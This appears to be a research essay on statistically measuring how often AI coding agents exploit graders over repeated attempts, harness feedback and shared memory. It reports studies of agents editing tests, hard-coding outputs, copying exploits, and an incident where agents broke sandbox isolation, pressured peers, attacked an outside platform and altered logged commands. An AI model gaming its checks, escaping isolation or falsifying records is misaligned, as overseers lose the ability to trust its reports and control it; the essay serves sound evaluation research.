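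share still clean ≈ c × Γ(α) × k⁻ᵅ

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of clean tasks by the same factor. For Beta(0.1, 4.9), the share is about 1.16 × k⁻⁰·¹. Ten times as many attempts reduce it by only about a fifth, and halving it takes about 1,000 times as many. If the rate were 2% on every task, the share would instead halve every 34 attempts.

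Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and at 159 harmful requests that attackers tried to get past models' safeguards. On each problem or request, failure fell exponentially, as the formula for a single task predicts, but the average over all of them usually followed a power law. They proved that a power-law density of success rates near zero is sufficient for this and, under mild conditions, necessary. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Attackers broke through on every request within the budget, so there was no group of near-zero rates, and failure fell faster than any power law.

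Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, derived the same Beta average and fitted it to mathematics and coding results. (Levi's p is the probability of failure, so α and β swap places.) The typical exponent was about 0.35, so ten times as many attempts cut the share of unsolved problems by slightly more than half. Levi also multiplied the curve by a maximum success rate below 100%, because some problems may never be solved. A curve for exploits needs a similar maximum, because some tasks may offer no way to game the grader.

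These exponents are for honest solving and deliberate attacks, and the exponent for spontaneous exploits may be quite different. Measuring it would take thousands of reviewed attempts per task.

### Do exploit rates really vary between tasks?

Exploit rates differ widely between kinds of task in several benchmarks. In *BAITBENCH*, judges classed 57.1% of final solutions as reward hacking overall, but only 16.3% on a classification task whose data contained no signal to learn. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues found gaming far more common on nine ambiguous problems than on the other 145. The exploit rate in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* was low for tasks that chained one or two steps, rose moderately at three and four, and jumped at five.

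*Hack-Verifiable Environments* directly varied the difficulty of each game over five levels, with harder levels giving models fewer guesses in Wordle, more disks in Tower of Hanoi and more initial shuffles in a sliding puzzle. For most models and games, the rate of hacking rose with each level. If this holds for coding tasks, exploits are concentrated in the tasks the model rarely solves honestly, which are also the tasks a retry loop attempts most often.

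A model can have a low rate because it often doesn't attempt the task. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate in *BAITBENCH*, at 20.8%, but 99 of its 178 judged runs contained no experiments. In the runs where it engaged with the task, the rate was 46.8%.

A flat curve can also arise without variation between tasks. Levi showed that a model with the same rate on every problem fits the data about as well if its attempts are correlated, so that each new attempt adds less than the one before. In one version, the i-th attempt counts as only 1/√i of an independent one, so ten attempts count as about five independent ones and 100 count as about 19. With a 2% exploit rate on every task, exploit@k would be 9.6% at ten attempts and 31% at 100, not far from the Beta model's 11.1% and 27.0%. To separate the explanations, a tester could repeat the whole batch under fresh conditions. If the tasks differ, mostly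 the same ones will produce exploits again. If something shared within the batch caused the correlation, such as a cached response, the exploits should move to other tasks.

Variation between tasks also affects how a developer should divide a fixed number of attempts among them. Meir and colleagues compare two methods: retrying each problem until it is solved, and moving to the next problem after every failure, then returning to the unsolved ones later. They prove that moving on after a single attempt solves the most problems for a given number of attempts if attempts are independent, and that it remains better with an imperfect grader, provided the grader's two error rates sum to less than one.

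Suppose the two methods are run on a large pool of tasks, split evenly between the feasible and impossible tasks above. Each method produces about 20 exploits per 1,000 attempts, because the exploit rate is 2% on every task. Retrying each task until something passes yields only about 18 honest results, because it takes an average of 50 attempts on each impossible task. Moving on after every attempt yields about 150, as long as untried tasks remain. Exploits therefore make up 53% of accepted results with retrying and 12% with moving on, even though the model and the grader are the same.

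### A case with 200 attempts per scenario

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports how often prompt injection attacks succeed, both per attempt and per scenario. In these attacks, an attacker hides an instruction in something an agent will read, such as an email, and hopes that the agent obeys it. The rates measure successful attacks rather than spontaneous exploits, but the arithmetic is the same.

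In the computer-use test, Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. The table shows results for models with extended thinking and without the extra safeguard that scans for injections. The last column shows how many scenarios we would expect to have at least one success if the attacker's success rate against a model were the same in all 14.

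| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected with equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% (70 of 2,800) | 6 of 14 | 13.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (63 of 2,800) | 4 of 14 | 13.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% (5 of 2,800) | 1 of 14 | 4.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% (2 of 2,800) | 2 of 14 | 1.9 |

If attacks on Fable 5 had the same 2.5% success rate in every scenario and each attempt were independent, a scenario would have only a 0.6% chance of remaining unbroken after 200 attempts. Eight of the 14 scenarios remained unbroken, so the attacks must have worked much better in some scenarios than in others, or the attempts within a scenario were not independent.

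The two figures for Fable 5 are consistent with more than one pattern of variation across scenarios. A Beta(0.16, 6.1) distribution of success rates roughly matches both figures, but so would a rate of 5.8% in six scenarios and zero in the other eight. These two possibilities would have very different consequences for an attacker with 10,000 attempts. The number of successes in each scenario would help distinguish them.

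Opus 5 had more successful attempts than Fable 5.1 but fewer broken scenarios, so their ranking depends on the measure. Anthropic says the difference in their attempt rates is indistinguishable from noise. The clustering of successes within scenarios is much clearer than the ranking. If five successes fell at random among 14 scenarios, the chance of all five landing in the same one would be about 1 in 38,000.

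Shade was optimised directly on these scenarios, and Anthropic calls the setup deliberately permissive because real attackers usually don't know their target and risk detection with each attempt. An optimised attacker may also repeat whatever works, which would produce clusters even if the scenarios were equally vulnerable to a new attack. A model retrying a task from a clean start can't remember what worked before, so this table doesn't estimate how much spontaneous exploits would cluster.

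The flattening is much harder to see with few attempts. In a separate benchmark of 1,804 attacks that people had devised in public competitions, the success rate against Fable 5 was 0.6% with one attempt and 6.5% with 15. If the rate per attempt were 0.6% everywhere, the rate with 15 attempts would be 8.6%, which is fairly close to the measured rate. Using many attempts can also hide differences between models. A stronger version of Shade broke all 40 coding scenarios against both Opus 5 with thinking and Sonnet 5 without it, although its success rate per attempt was 91% against Opus 5 and 40% against Sonnet 5.

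The system card also shows that the software around a model can affect the rate reported for that model. When a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. One of the two successes against Fable 5.1 in the table came through Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the original attacker, the published attack success rate for Fable 5.1 was 9.26%, but Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded.

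### Predicting exploit@k from few attempts

The unbiased estimator needs at least k attempts per task, which is expensive when k is 1,000 and each attempt runs for hours. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, developed a way to forecast pass@k for large k from much smaller samples. Applied to exploits, it starts with the number of exploits c in the N attempts at each task. If rates vary as Beta(α, β), the probability of that count is:

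C(N, c) × B(α + c, β + N − c) / B(α, β)

Multiplying these probabilities over all tasks gives the likelihood of the whole data set. The tester then finds the α and β that maximize this likelihood and puts them into the Beta formula to get a forecast for any k. N can differ between tasks, so the tester can make more attempts on the tasks where they are most informative.

Kazdan and colleagues give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and break ties in favour of the one with the fewest attempts. When the successes are exploits, this concentrates attempts on tasks that have produced few or none. Once a task has produced several exploits, it will almost certainly produce another within 1,000 attempts, so measuring its rate more precisely hardly changes the forecast. For a simpler estimator, they show that the ideal number of attempts at a problem with success rate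 p is proportional to √(p(1 − p)²ᵏ⁻¹), where k is the number of attempts being forecast. This is largest at p = 1/(2k), so a forecast for 1,000 attempts depends most on tasks where the model cheats about once in 2,000 attempts.

They tested the method on between 100 and 200 problems from each of several data sets covering code, mathematics and harmful requests, with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. They calculated the true pass@k from the full record and used each method to predict it up to k = 1,000 from a small part of the record, mostly between one and 100 attempts per problem. Their method had the lowest mean squared error across the models and data sets, and for some models its error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms, a common method, sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. The binned Beta fit that Schaeffer and colleagues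 had used tended to predict too few successes at large k.

In a simulation with 64 problems and 256 attempts in total, the typical error in predicted pass@1000 was about 0.4 percentage points with equal allocation and 0.25 with the adaptive rule. The binned fit with equal allocation had a typical error of 17 points. The simulation was a favourable test because the success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is itself a Beta distribution. Kazdan and colleagues also say that the benefit of adaptive allocation was difficult to isolate in the real data.

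### When the forecast fails

A forecast is least reliable when it depends on exploits too rare to have appeared in the sample. Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts at each of 100 tasks and finds frequent exploits on ten of them and none on the other 90. If the true rate on those 90 is zero, exploit@1000 is 10%. If it is 0.1%, exploit@1000 is 67%. The tester can't rule out either rate, because even at 0.1% there is a 17% chance that all 1,800 attempts at those tasks would be free of exploits.

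If no attempt at any task produces an exploit, the fitted model can't give a useful forecast. Its likelihood is greatest as α approaches zero, so it predicts that the model being tested will never cheat, whatever k is. But after 20 clean attempts at each of 100 randomly chosen tasks, exploit@1000 could still be as high as about 78%.

Adding more tasks doesn't solve this problem. Single attempts at a million tasks could establish an average exploit rate of 2% precisely, but exploit@100 could still be anything from 2% (if the model always cheats on 2% of tasks and never on the rest) to 86.7% (if its rate is the same on all of them). *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves more generally that, with n attempts at each randomly drawn task, the counts determine only the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ. Those averages are enough to calculate pass@k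 for every k up to n, but in general not for larger k, even with unlimited tasks.

They used 10,000 recorded attempts per problem to test what an evaluation with only 16 attempts per problem could have established about success within 1,000 attempts. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest possible share of unsolved problems was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. The factor of 1.5 came from a set of programming-contest problems, and it is small only because most of those problems remain unsolved. Their pass@1000 could still have been anywhere from 22.5% to 49.7%. With 64 attempts per problem, that range shrank almost to a single value, 28.7%. Rare exploits are more like this case than the others, since 87 of the 140 problems had no success in 10,000 attempts. All these ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar problems, so a real evaluation of 140 would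 be less certain.

A tester with a limited budget may therefore have to choose between measuring the average exploit rate well, which takes many tasks, and forecasting exploit@k for large k, which also takes many attempts at each task.

Singh and Singh also give a simple bound that makes no assumption about how the rates are distributed. Let a and b be the lower and upper 95% limits for the share of tasks that stay clean through n attempts. For any larger k, the share that stays clean through k attempts is between aᵏᐟⁿ and b. In the example with 90 clean tasks out of 100 after 20 attempts, a is 82.4% and b is 95.1%, so exploit@100 is between 5% and 62%, and exploit@1000 is between 5% and 99.99%. A narrower forecast needs more information from the counts or an assumption about the distribution.

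That assumption can be badly wrong. On one set of school mathematics problems, the model solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than 20% of the time. The Beta forecast for the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was 0.001%, but the best estimate from all 10,000 attempts was 0.21%. No Beta distribution is a good fit for 126 easy problems and one extremely hard one. The corresponding mistake with exploits would be to miss one badly designed grader among hundreds of sound ones.

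Tasks that are impossible to exploit cause a different error. In a simulation by Kazdan and colleagues, half the problems had a success rate of 30% and half had a rate of zero. When attempts were limited and divided equally among the problems, the fit could not distinguish impossible problems from very hard ones and predicted too many successes. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved problems corrected this much faster. Even their full record can't distinguish rates below about 1 in 10,000 from zero, so it can't be used to test forecasts that depend on such rates. AI companies need those forecasts because their models may make millions of attempts.

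A forecast also applies only to the conditions in which the tester collected the data. As Singh and Singh note, changing the prompt, the scorer or a resource limit changes the success rates, so a developer who patches a grader has to start the estimate again. Kazdan and colleagues' method also assumes that the success rate on each task stays fixed from one attempt to the next, so it excludes agents that reflect on their failures or use test output to repair code. If a harness passes such information to later attempts, a curve based on attempts made without it could be far too low.

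## What changes when attempts learn from earlier ones or from each other?

The exploit@k curve can't show whether learning from other attempts makes exploits more likely, because it also rises when attempts are independent. A better measure is the hazard from survival analysis, which here is the probability that the first exploit on a task comes at attempt j, given that all earlier attempts were clean.

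The hazard is easy to calculate from a complete log. If a model exploits the grader in 20 of 1,000 tasks on the first attempt, the hazard for that attempt is 2.0%. If it then exploits the grader in 16 of the remaining 980 tasks on the second attempt, the hazard for that attempt is 1.6%.

When attempts are independent and each task has a fixed exploit rate p, the hazard at attempt j is the average of p(1 − p)ʲ⁻¹ over all tasks, divided by the average of (1 − p)ʲ⁻¹. This is an average of the tasks' exploit rates, weighted by each task's chance of having no exploit before attempt j. Tasks with low rates get more weight at later attempts, so the hazard falls if the rates differ and stays flat if they are all the same. If the log follows every task to the end, a rising hazard therefore means that something changed between attempts.

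That condition matters because an ordinary retry loop stops running a task once an attempt passes. The table shows four cases in which the hazard starts at 2%.

| Case | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 5 | Attempt 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate on every task | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Rates vary between tasks as Beta(0.1, 4.9) | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Loop stops at the first pass | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
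| Each clean attempt adds one point to the rate | 2.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 11.0% |

In the third case, half the tasks are feasible (h = 0.30) with a 1% exploit rate, half are impossible with a 3% rate, and every exploit passes. The model learns nothing, but the hazard still rises because honest passes remove feasible tasks, so impossible ones make up a larger share of those remaining. A tester can avoid this by running further attempts after a pass, or by using only tasks that can't be passed honestly.

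A falling hazard doesn't rule out an effect of feedback. If rates vary as in the second case and feedback makes the model 10% more likely to exploit every task, the hazard at the second attempt is 1.8%, which is still lower than at the first. Small rises are also hard to detect, since chance could easily produce a rise from 2% to 3% even with 1,000 tasks.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

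To build the benchmark *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests of existing coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. For example, a test of a counting function might expect 3 where the correct answer is 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different results for the same input. A program that follows the instructions fails both versions, so every pass is an exploit.

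This removes the need for a judge to decide which passes are gamed, which is an advantage because the judging models in the study caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating on the more complex tasks. But the benchmark's cheating rate leaves out exploits that fail, so it measures e rather than p.

The benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. Each task appears in both versions. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues checked that the known correct fix failed the altered tests and dropped any task where it passed. Agents could read and edit the tests, although the prompt prohibited edits. They had up to ten submissions per task, and the harness reported the failed tests after each one.

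Allowing multiple submissions raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. It also raised the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail.

The rise from 33% to 38% is weak evidence for that explanation. If each submission had an independent 33% chance of cheating, ten submissions would produce at least one cheat on 98% of tasks. The 38% figure implies that models later cheated on only about 7% of the tasks where their first submission was clean. That is a chance of under 1% for each of the nine further submissions, compared with 33% for the first. These estimates assume that models treat a first submission the same way whether or not more are allowed, and that they use all ten. Most of the cheating was in combinations of model and task where the model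 cheated on its first submission.

Feedback may still have had an effect, because the models could run the tests themselves before submitting. Some of the 33% may have cheated only after seeing their honest code fail. The average could also hide a large effect on one model.

### How the rest of the harness changed the rate

Zhong and colleagues compared a minimal scaffold with a fuller one that added tools such as a text editor. On the SWE-bench tasks, models cheated more with the fuller scaffold, and their honest performance also improved. On LiveCodeBench, most models cheated more with the fuller scaffold even when their honest performance fell, with o3 the main exception. The researchers suspect that training on scaffolds with tools makes models more inclined to cheat when tools are present.

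A simpler possible explanation for the increase on LiveCodeBench is that the model had more opportunities to cheat, without any change in its inclination. The minimal scaffold put the tests in the prompt and gave the model no tools, so it couldn't edit them. The fuller scaffold stored the tests in a file that the model could edit and raised the limit from 10 turns to 25.

Giving agents a way to stop had a much larger effect. The strict prompt told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, but the harness kept reporting failures and required them to continue for a fixed number of turns. When agents could instead flag the task for a human and end the run, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

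Flagging a task also ends the loop early, but that probably explains little of the fall, since a limit of one submission lowered the average rate by only five points. More likely, the option to flag gave GPT-5 an accepted way to do what the prompt had asked. A developer who saw only the 54% rate could easily attribute it to the model, when it depended heavily on the lack of that option.

The study also found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier SWE-bench tasks, whereas in the games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, harder levels led to more hacking. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand a complex codebase even to cheat in it. Difficulty can therefore raise or lower the exploit rate, depending on whether it makes the honest solution or the exploit harder.

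### Do newer models still cheat on impossible tests?

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested seven models on 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. Each model worked through 120 episodes. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K3 each cheated in 65% to 69% of episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 86%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them.

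These rates depend heavily on an ambiguity in the prompt, which told agents to follow the specification but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. In a further 280 episodes, Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, and no model cheated. In *ImpossibleBench*, a stricter prompt similarly cut GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%. But GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time on the SWE-bench tasks with a strict prompt, so a clear instruction may not work as well on larger codebases.

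Ozer and Nti also tested whether pressure, including a prompt about repeated failure, increased cheating. The effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. But two of the five models in that test never cheated and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of episodes, which left little room for pressure to make a difference.

Newer models can be more prone to cheating than older ones. In *CheatBench*, newer models such as GPT-6 Astra found more of the planted clues than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and used a larger share of the clues they found.

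### Is hacking "addictive"?

If the hazard rises, a tester still has to find out what changed. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* studied this using repeated games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, in its Hack-Verifiable TextArena. The answer to each game was in a file the model could find and read. Three models each played 20 runs of ten games, with memory of the earlier games in the run. Two others, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, never hacked in this set-up.

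The paper calls hacking "addictive" because the hacking rate after a first hack was far above the overall rate. The first hack often came several games into the run.

If a model hacks more often after an earlier hack in the same run than it does overall, that alone doesn't show that one hack leads to another. The model might hack in 90% of games in a quarter of its runs and never in the rest, perhaps because of some difference in the opening prompt. Its overall rate would then be 22.5% and its rate after an earlier hack 90%, even though no game affects the next.

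The timing of the first hack is better evidence. If the runs had differed from the start in this way, 90% of those that hacked would have done so in the first game. A late first hack followed by near-certain repetition suggests that something changed during the run. But with only 20 runs per model, the chance that a clean run first hacks in any given game is very uncertain. If one of 20 previously clean runs hacks in a game, the result is compatible with a chance anywhere from 1% to 24%.

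The only change may have been that the model now knew where the answer was. In a separate Wordle experiment, the paper varied how hard the file was to find. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 never hacked when they had to look for the file and hacked in every run when the prompt told them its location, so knowing the location was enough, without an earlier hack.

A memory reset would help show why runs keep hacking after their first hack. A tester could copy each run just after that hack and continue the copies with full memory, no memory, or only a note of the file's location. If the hacking rate stays high without memory, the runs probably differed from the start. If the note produces the same rate as full memory, knowing the location is enough to explain the repetition. "Addictive" would be a fair description only if full memory produced more hacking than the note did.

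Repeated hacks also add little information about how often a model starts to hack. If the correlation between games in the same run is 0.9, 200 games in 20 runs give only about as much information as 22 independent games. To estimate how often hacking starts, a tester should count only the first hack in each run and report the repetition rate separately.

### Longer chains and larger budgets

Exploit rates often rise as tasks get longer, but they would rise even if the hazard p, the chance of a first exploit at each step, stayed constant. Comparing the measured rates with 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is now the number of steps, shows whether the hazard changed.

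*Reward Hacking Benchmark* chains up to seven steps, with later steps depending on the output of earlier ones. In its main task set, five-step chains had an average exploit rate of 8.1%. A constant rate of 1.7% per step would give that figure for five steps, and 3.3% for two, 6.5% for four and 11.2% for seven. The reported rates instead jumped at five steps, then levelled off or fell slightly.

The jump implies a higher hazard at the fifth step, but the paper offers an explanation that doesn't involve the agent's history. The agent can check its own work in the first four steps. In the fifth, the grader uses data or conditions hidden from the agent for the first time, so the agent can't tell whether an honest solution is good enough. It might exploit that step just as often without having done the first four. A tester could check this by comparing the fifth step alone with the fifth step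 at the end of a chain, since the benchmark can also run each step separately.

The samples are also small. The benchmark ran five chains of each length for each of 13 models, or 65 chains per length, so 8.1% is about five chains, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 17%. The share of chains with at least one exploit shouldn't fall as chains get longer, so the slight dip after five steps is probably noise or the result of runs that ended early.

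*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents have more steps to improve a program. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agent sees tests of individual features, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. The "reward hacking gap" is the difference between the pass rates on the two sets of tests. Most of the gap came from programs whose features didn't work together, and deliberate exploits were rare, so the gap shouldn't be read as an exploit rate.

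More steps didn't close the gap. The typical gap grew late in the search for Codex and Claude Code. It stayed flatter for Autoresearch, a search program that always keeps the best-scoring version so far.

An appendix reports an earlier study in which agents spent 100 steps optimising kernels. At step 10, the share of tasks with a better visible score was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with better performance in realistic use. By step 100, the difference was 57.8 points. If we treat these differences as the share of tasks with a false improvement, the formula with a constant hazard of 3.0% per step would give 26.4% at step 10 and 95% at step 100. For the share to reach only 57.8%, the hazard must have averaged about 0.6% per step after step 10.

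Zhao and colleagues say the widening difference is consistent with compounding, in which later steps increasingly select exploits. The difference is at least as consistent with a falling hazard and tasks that differ in how easy they are to game. The figures can't rule out compounding, because a later step can also turn a false improvement into a real one, which narrows the difference.

The search program AIDE builds new versions mainly on the best-scoring earlier one, so it can carry an exploit into later attempts. In one AIDE run, Codex was trying to write a C compiler and produced a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a table of stored outputs that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected the table. Any version built on that table would inherit the exploit, so the table and nine versions built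 on it would contain ten instances of the exploit but only one independent discovery.

### When agents copy each other

Parallel attempts can also copy exploits from each other if they share code or memory. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they regularly bypassed the grader. They then gave 14 other models examples of the trained models' passing code. The examples came from different tasks, so the other models could copy the method but not the answer.

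A model whose first submission failed received the error output and could try again. The table shows results for five models with ten examples from one of the trained models.

| Model | First submissions with an exploit | Tasks exploited after feedback, among those that failed at first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
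| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |

The columns cover different tasks, so feedback may not explain why the first three models look worse in the second column and the last two look better. A first submission that bypassed the grader ended the interaction, so most of Opus 4.7's exploits are missing from the second column. For that model, the column covers only tasks on which it had neither solved the problem nor bypassed the grader.

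The result for GPT-5.5 is harder to explain if feedback had no effect. At 0.4% per submission, it would need about 70 independent submissions to reach 24.9%. However, the tasks it failed at first may be ones it is more likely to exploit, and the estimate has a standard deviation of almost ten points between runs.

In a related experiment, Opus 4.7 wrote code from an untrained model's plans and never bypassed the grader. A tester who estimated its exploit rate from attempts like those would conclude that selecting among attempts could produce almost no exploits, however many attempts the harness made. But when Opus 4.7 saw shared examples, 85% of its first submissions contained an exploit. The examples alone don't explain that rate, since GPT-5.5 saw examples from the same source and almost never copied the method on its first submission.

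Hu and colleagues also worked out when an exploit should spread through a chain of agents, each learning from the previous one's passing code. Suppose a small share x of the passing code contains the exploit. An agent that sees k examples has about a kx chance of seeing an exploited one, and copies it with probability θ. If the agent solves a share u of tasks honestly, the exploited share of its own passing code is about:

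(kθ/u) × x

The exploit spreads if kθ/u is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With five examples and a 5% chance of copying, kθ/u is 0.5 when the agent solves half its tasks and 1.25 when it solves only a fifth. If the exploit starts in 1% of passing code, three rounds of copying would reduce its share to about 0.1% in the first case and raise it to 2.0% in the second. The agent is equally likely to copy in both cases, but on easier tasks it produces more honest solutions, which reduce the exploit's share of passing code.

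The experimental results fit this. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the exploits. On tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved no more than half the time, one exploit became more common along its chains, even after the model that introduced it was gone. The comments justifying the exploit also became more frequent and more persuasive.

When attempts share information, a log should distinguish discovering an exploit from copying one. In a hypothetical run of 100 parallel attempts, one agent finds an exploit and saves it to shared memory. Sixty others read it and 30 of them use it, while the remaining 39 never see it and don't exploit the grader. The raw exploit rate is 31%. But of the 40 agents that never read about the exploit, only one used it, so the discovery rate is 2.5%. Half of the agents that read about it copied it.

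The raw rate could be very different if the batch were run again. With a 1% chance of discovery per attempt, 37% of batches of 100 would contain no discovery and so no exploits. The uncertainty should therefore be calculated from the number of separate batches, not the number of attempts.

### The OpenAI agents that shared a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, in sandboxes that were meant to be isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, many about ways to cheat the scorer. About 700 of these agents later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer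 worked.

Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Once the agents could communicate, exploits spread quickly. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had developed a universal cheat within four hours. An agent launched two days later might have started with an empty conversation, but if it read the agents' shared board before cheating, its exploit wasn't a first-attempt exploit.

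Some agents also deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and others pressured agents with little budget left to take the same risk. An ordinary results log would record such a run as a failure, even if it helped other agents cheat. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and in a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received assignments that traced back to it.

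Neither 1,200 nor 700 can therefore be treated as a count of independent decisions to cheat. Of the agents on the board, 58% (700 of 1,200) joined the attack, but that figure doesn't measure how often an isolated agent would have done so. The approximately 1,300 transcripts METR examined can't provide that rate either, because its analysis covered only agents that had used the board.

METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases it saw were small in scale, but it knew of at least one that its automated search had missed. A log used to count exploits should therefore come from a system that the agents can't alter.

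A tester can check for this kind of leak by calculating the hazard by clock time instead of by attempt number. If parallel attempts are separate and the tester randomly assigns models and tasks to start times, agents that start late should cheat no more often than agents that start early. In the OpenAI incident, agents that found the board during the attack joined in very quickly.

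## How can an experiment divide gaming between model and harness?

A log can show that an agent's exploit rate rose, but usually not whether the same model would have behaved differently in another harness. Harbor, a framework for running agent evaluations, publishes 1,000 recorded runs with separate labels for harness-level cheating (469 runs) and task-level reward hacking (373 runs). These labels are useful for testing judges, but a tester has to run the model in another harness to learn how it would behave there.

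### Four harnesses, the same tasks

In a crossed design, every model attempts every task under every harness, with the same grader throughout. Two models and four harnesses are enough to separate propensity, selection and feedback. In the example below, model A exploits the grader in 2% of independent attempts and model B in 0.5%, and each model's rate is the same on every task. Every exploit outscores honest work, and the selector keeps the top score. Feedback makes model A more likely to exploit and has no effect on model B. The percentages below are the share of tasks on which the harness delivers an exploit.

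| What the harness does | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Makes one attempt | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Makes ten independent attempts and delivers one at random | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Makes ten independent attempts and delivers the selector's choice | 18.3% | 4.9% |
| Makes ten informed retries and delivers the same selector's choice | 30.0% | 4.9% |

With one attempt each, the gap between the models is a difference in first-attempt propensity, because there is no selection or feedback.

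A random pick from ten independent attempts is as likely to be an exploit as a single attempt, so the top two rows should match. If they don't, running ten attempts side by side has changed them, perhaps through a shared cache or a tighter time limit. The tester should find the cause before trusting any other comparison.

Replacing the random pick with the real selector isolates the effect of selection, which adds 16.3 percentage points for model A. This comparison needs no extra runs because both harnesses can use the same ten attempts.

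Comparing independent attempts with retries informed by earlier attempts isolates the effect of that feedback, provided both conditions use the same number of attempts and the same selector. If the informed retries stopped at the first passing attempt while the independent condition always ran ten, the comparison would mix the effect of feedback with the effect of stopping early.

Feedback adds 11.7 points for model A and nothing for model B. Statisticians call this an interaction. It can't be attributed to the model or the harness alone, because the harness supplied the feedback but only model A responded by exploiting the grader more.

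Each harness in the table differs from the one above it by a single change, so that a difference in gaming can be traced to that change. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), by contrast, an automated search repeatedly rewrote an agent's harness. Reward hacking on 38 held-out combinations of kernel and training context declined over the sequence, but the paper acknowledges that the rates don't show which rewrites were responsible.

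The experiment also has to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of telling a 2% gaming rate from a 0.5% rate, a tester needs about 860 independent first attempts per model, and more if many of the attempts repeat the same tasks.

### Keeping the opportunity the same

A harness that hides the tests will lower the exploit rate even if the model is just as willing to cheat. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software bugs, Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the published fix instead of deriving one. Scores dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the repository history and restricted internet access. The drop shows how much the model had relied on looking up answers, but it doesn't show whether the model had become less inclined to look them up.

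The harnesses in a crossed design therefore need the same tools, file permissions, network access and time limit per attempt. Informed retries make this difficult because a test message that reveals the expected output also gives the model something to hard-code. A tester can add a fifth harness in which the model sees the expected output in the prompt but has no earlier failed attempts. If exploits are as common there as in the informed retries, knowing the answer is enough to explain the increase.

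Gerson and Aditya built similar controls into a study of why models cheat at games. The main game was tic-tac-toe on a 6×6 board, against an opponent the model could not realistically beat without help. The prompt told each model to read the game's code, which gave it a chance to notice the exploit. Each model also played a practice game first to learn how strong the opponent was. These controls made differences in cheating less likely to come from one model overlooking the exploit or underestimating the task.

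They also gave the models a legitimate way to win by trading points for hints. Without hints, every cheating rate was close to 0% or 100%, so the effect of any other change would be hard to see. With hints, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro cheated more as each hint required more points, and the models became easier to tell apart.

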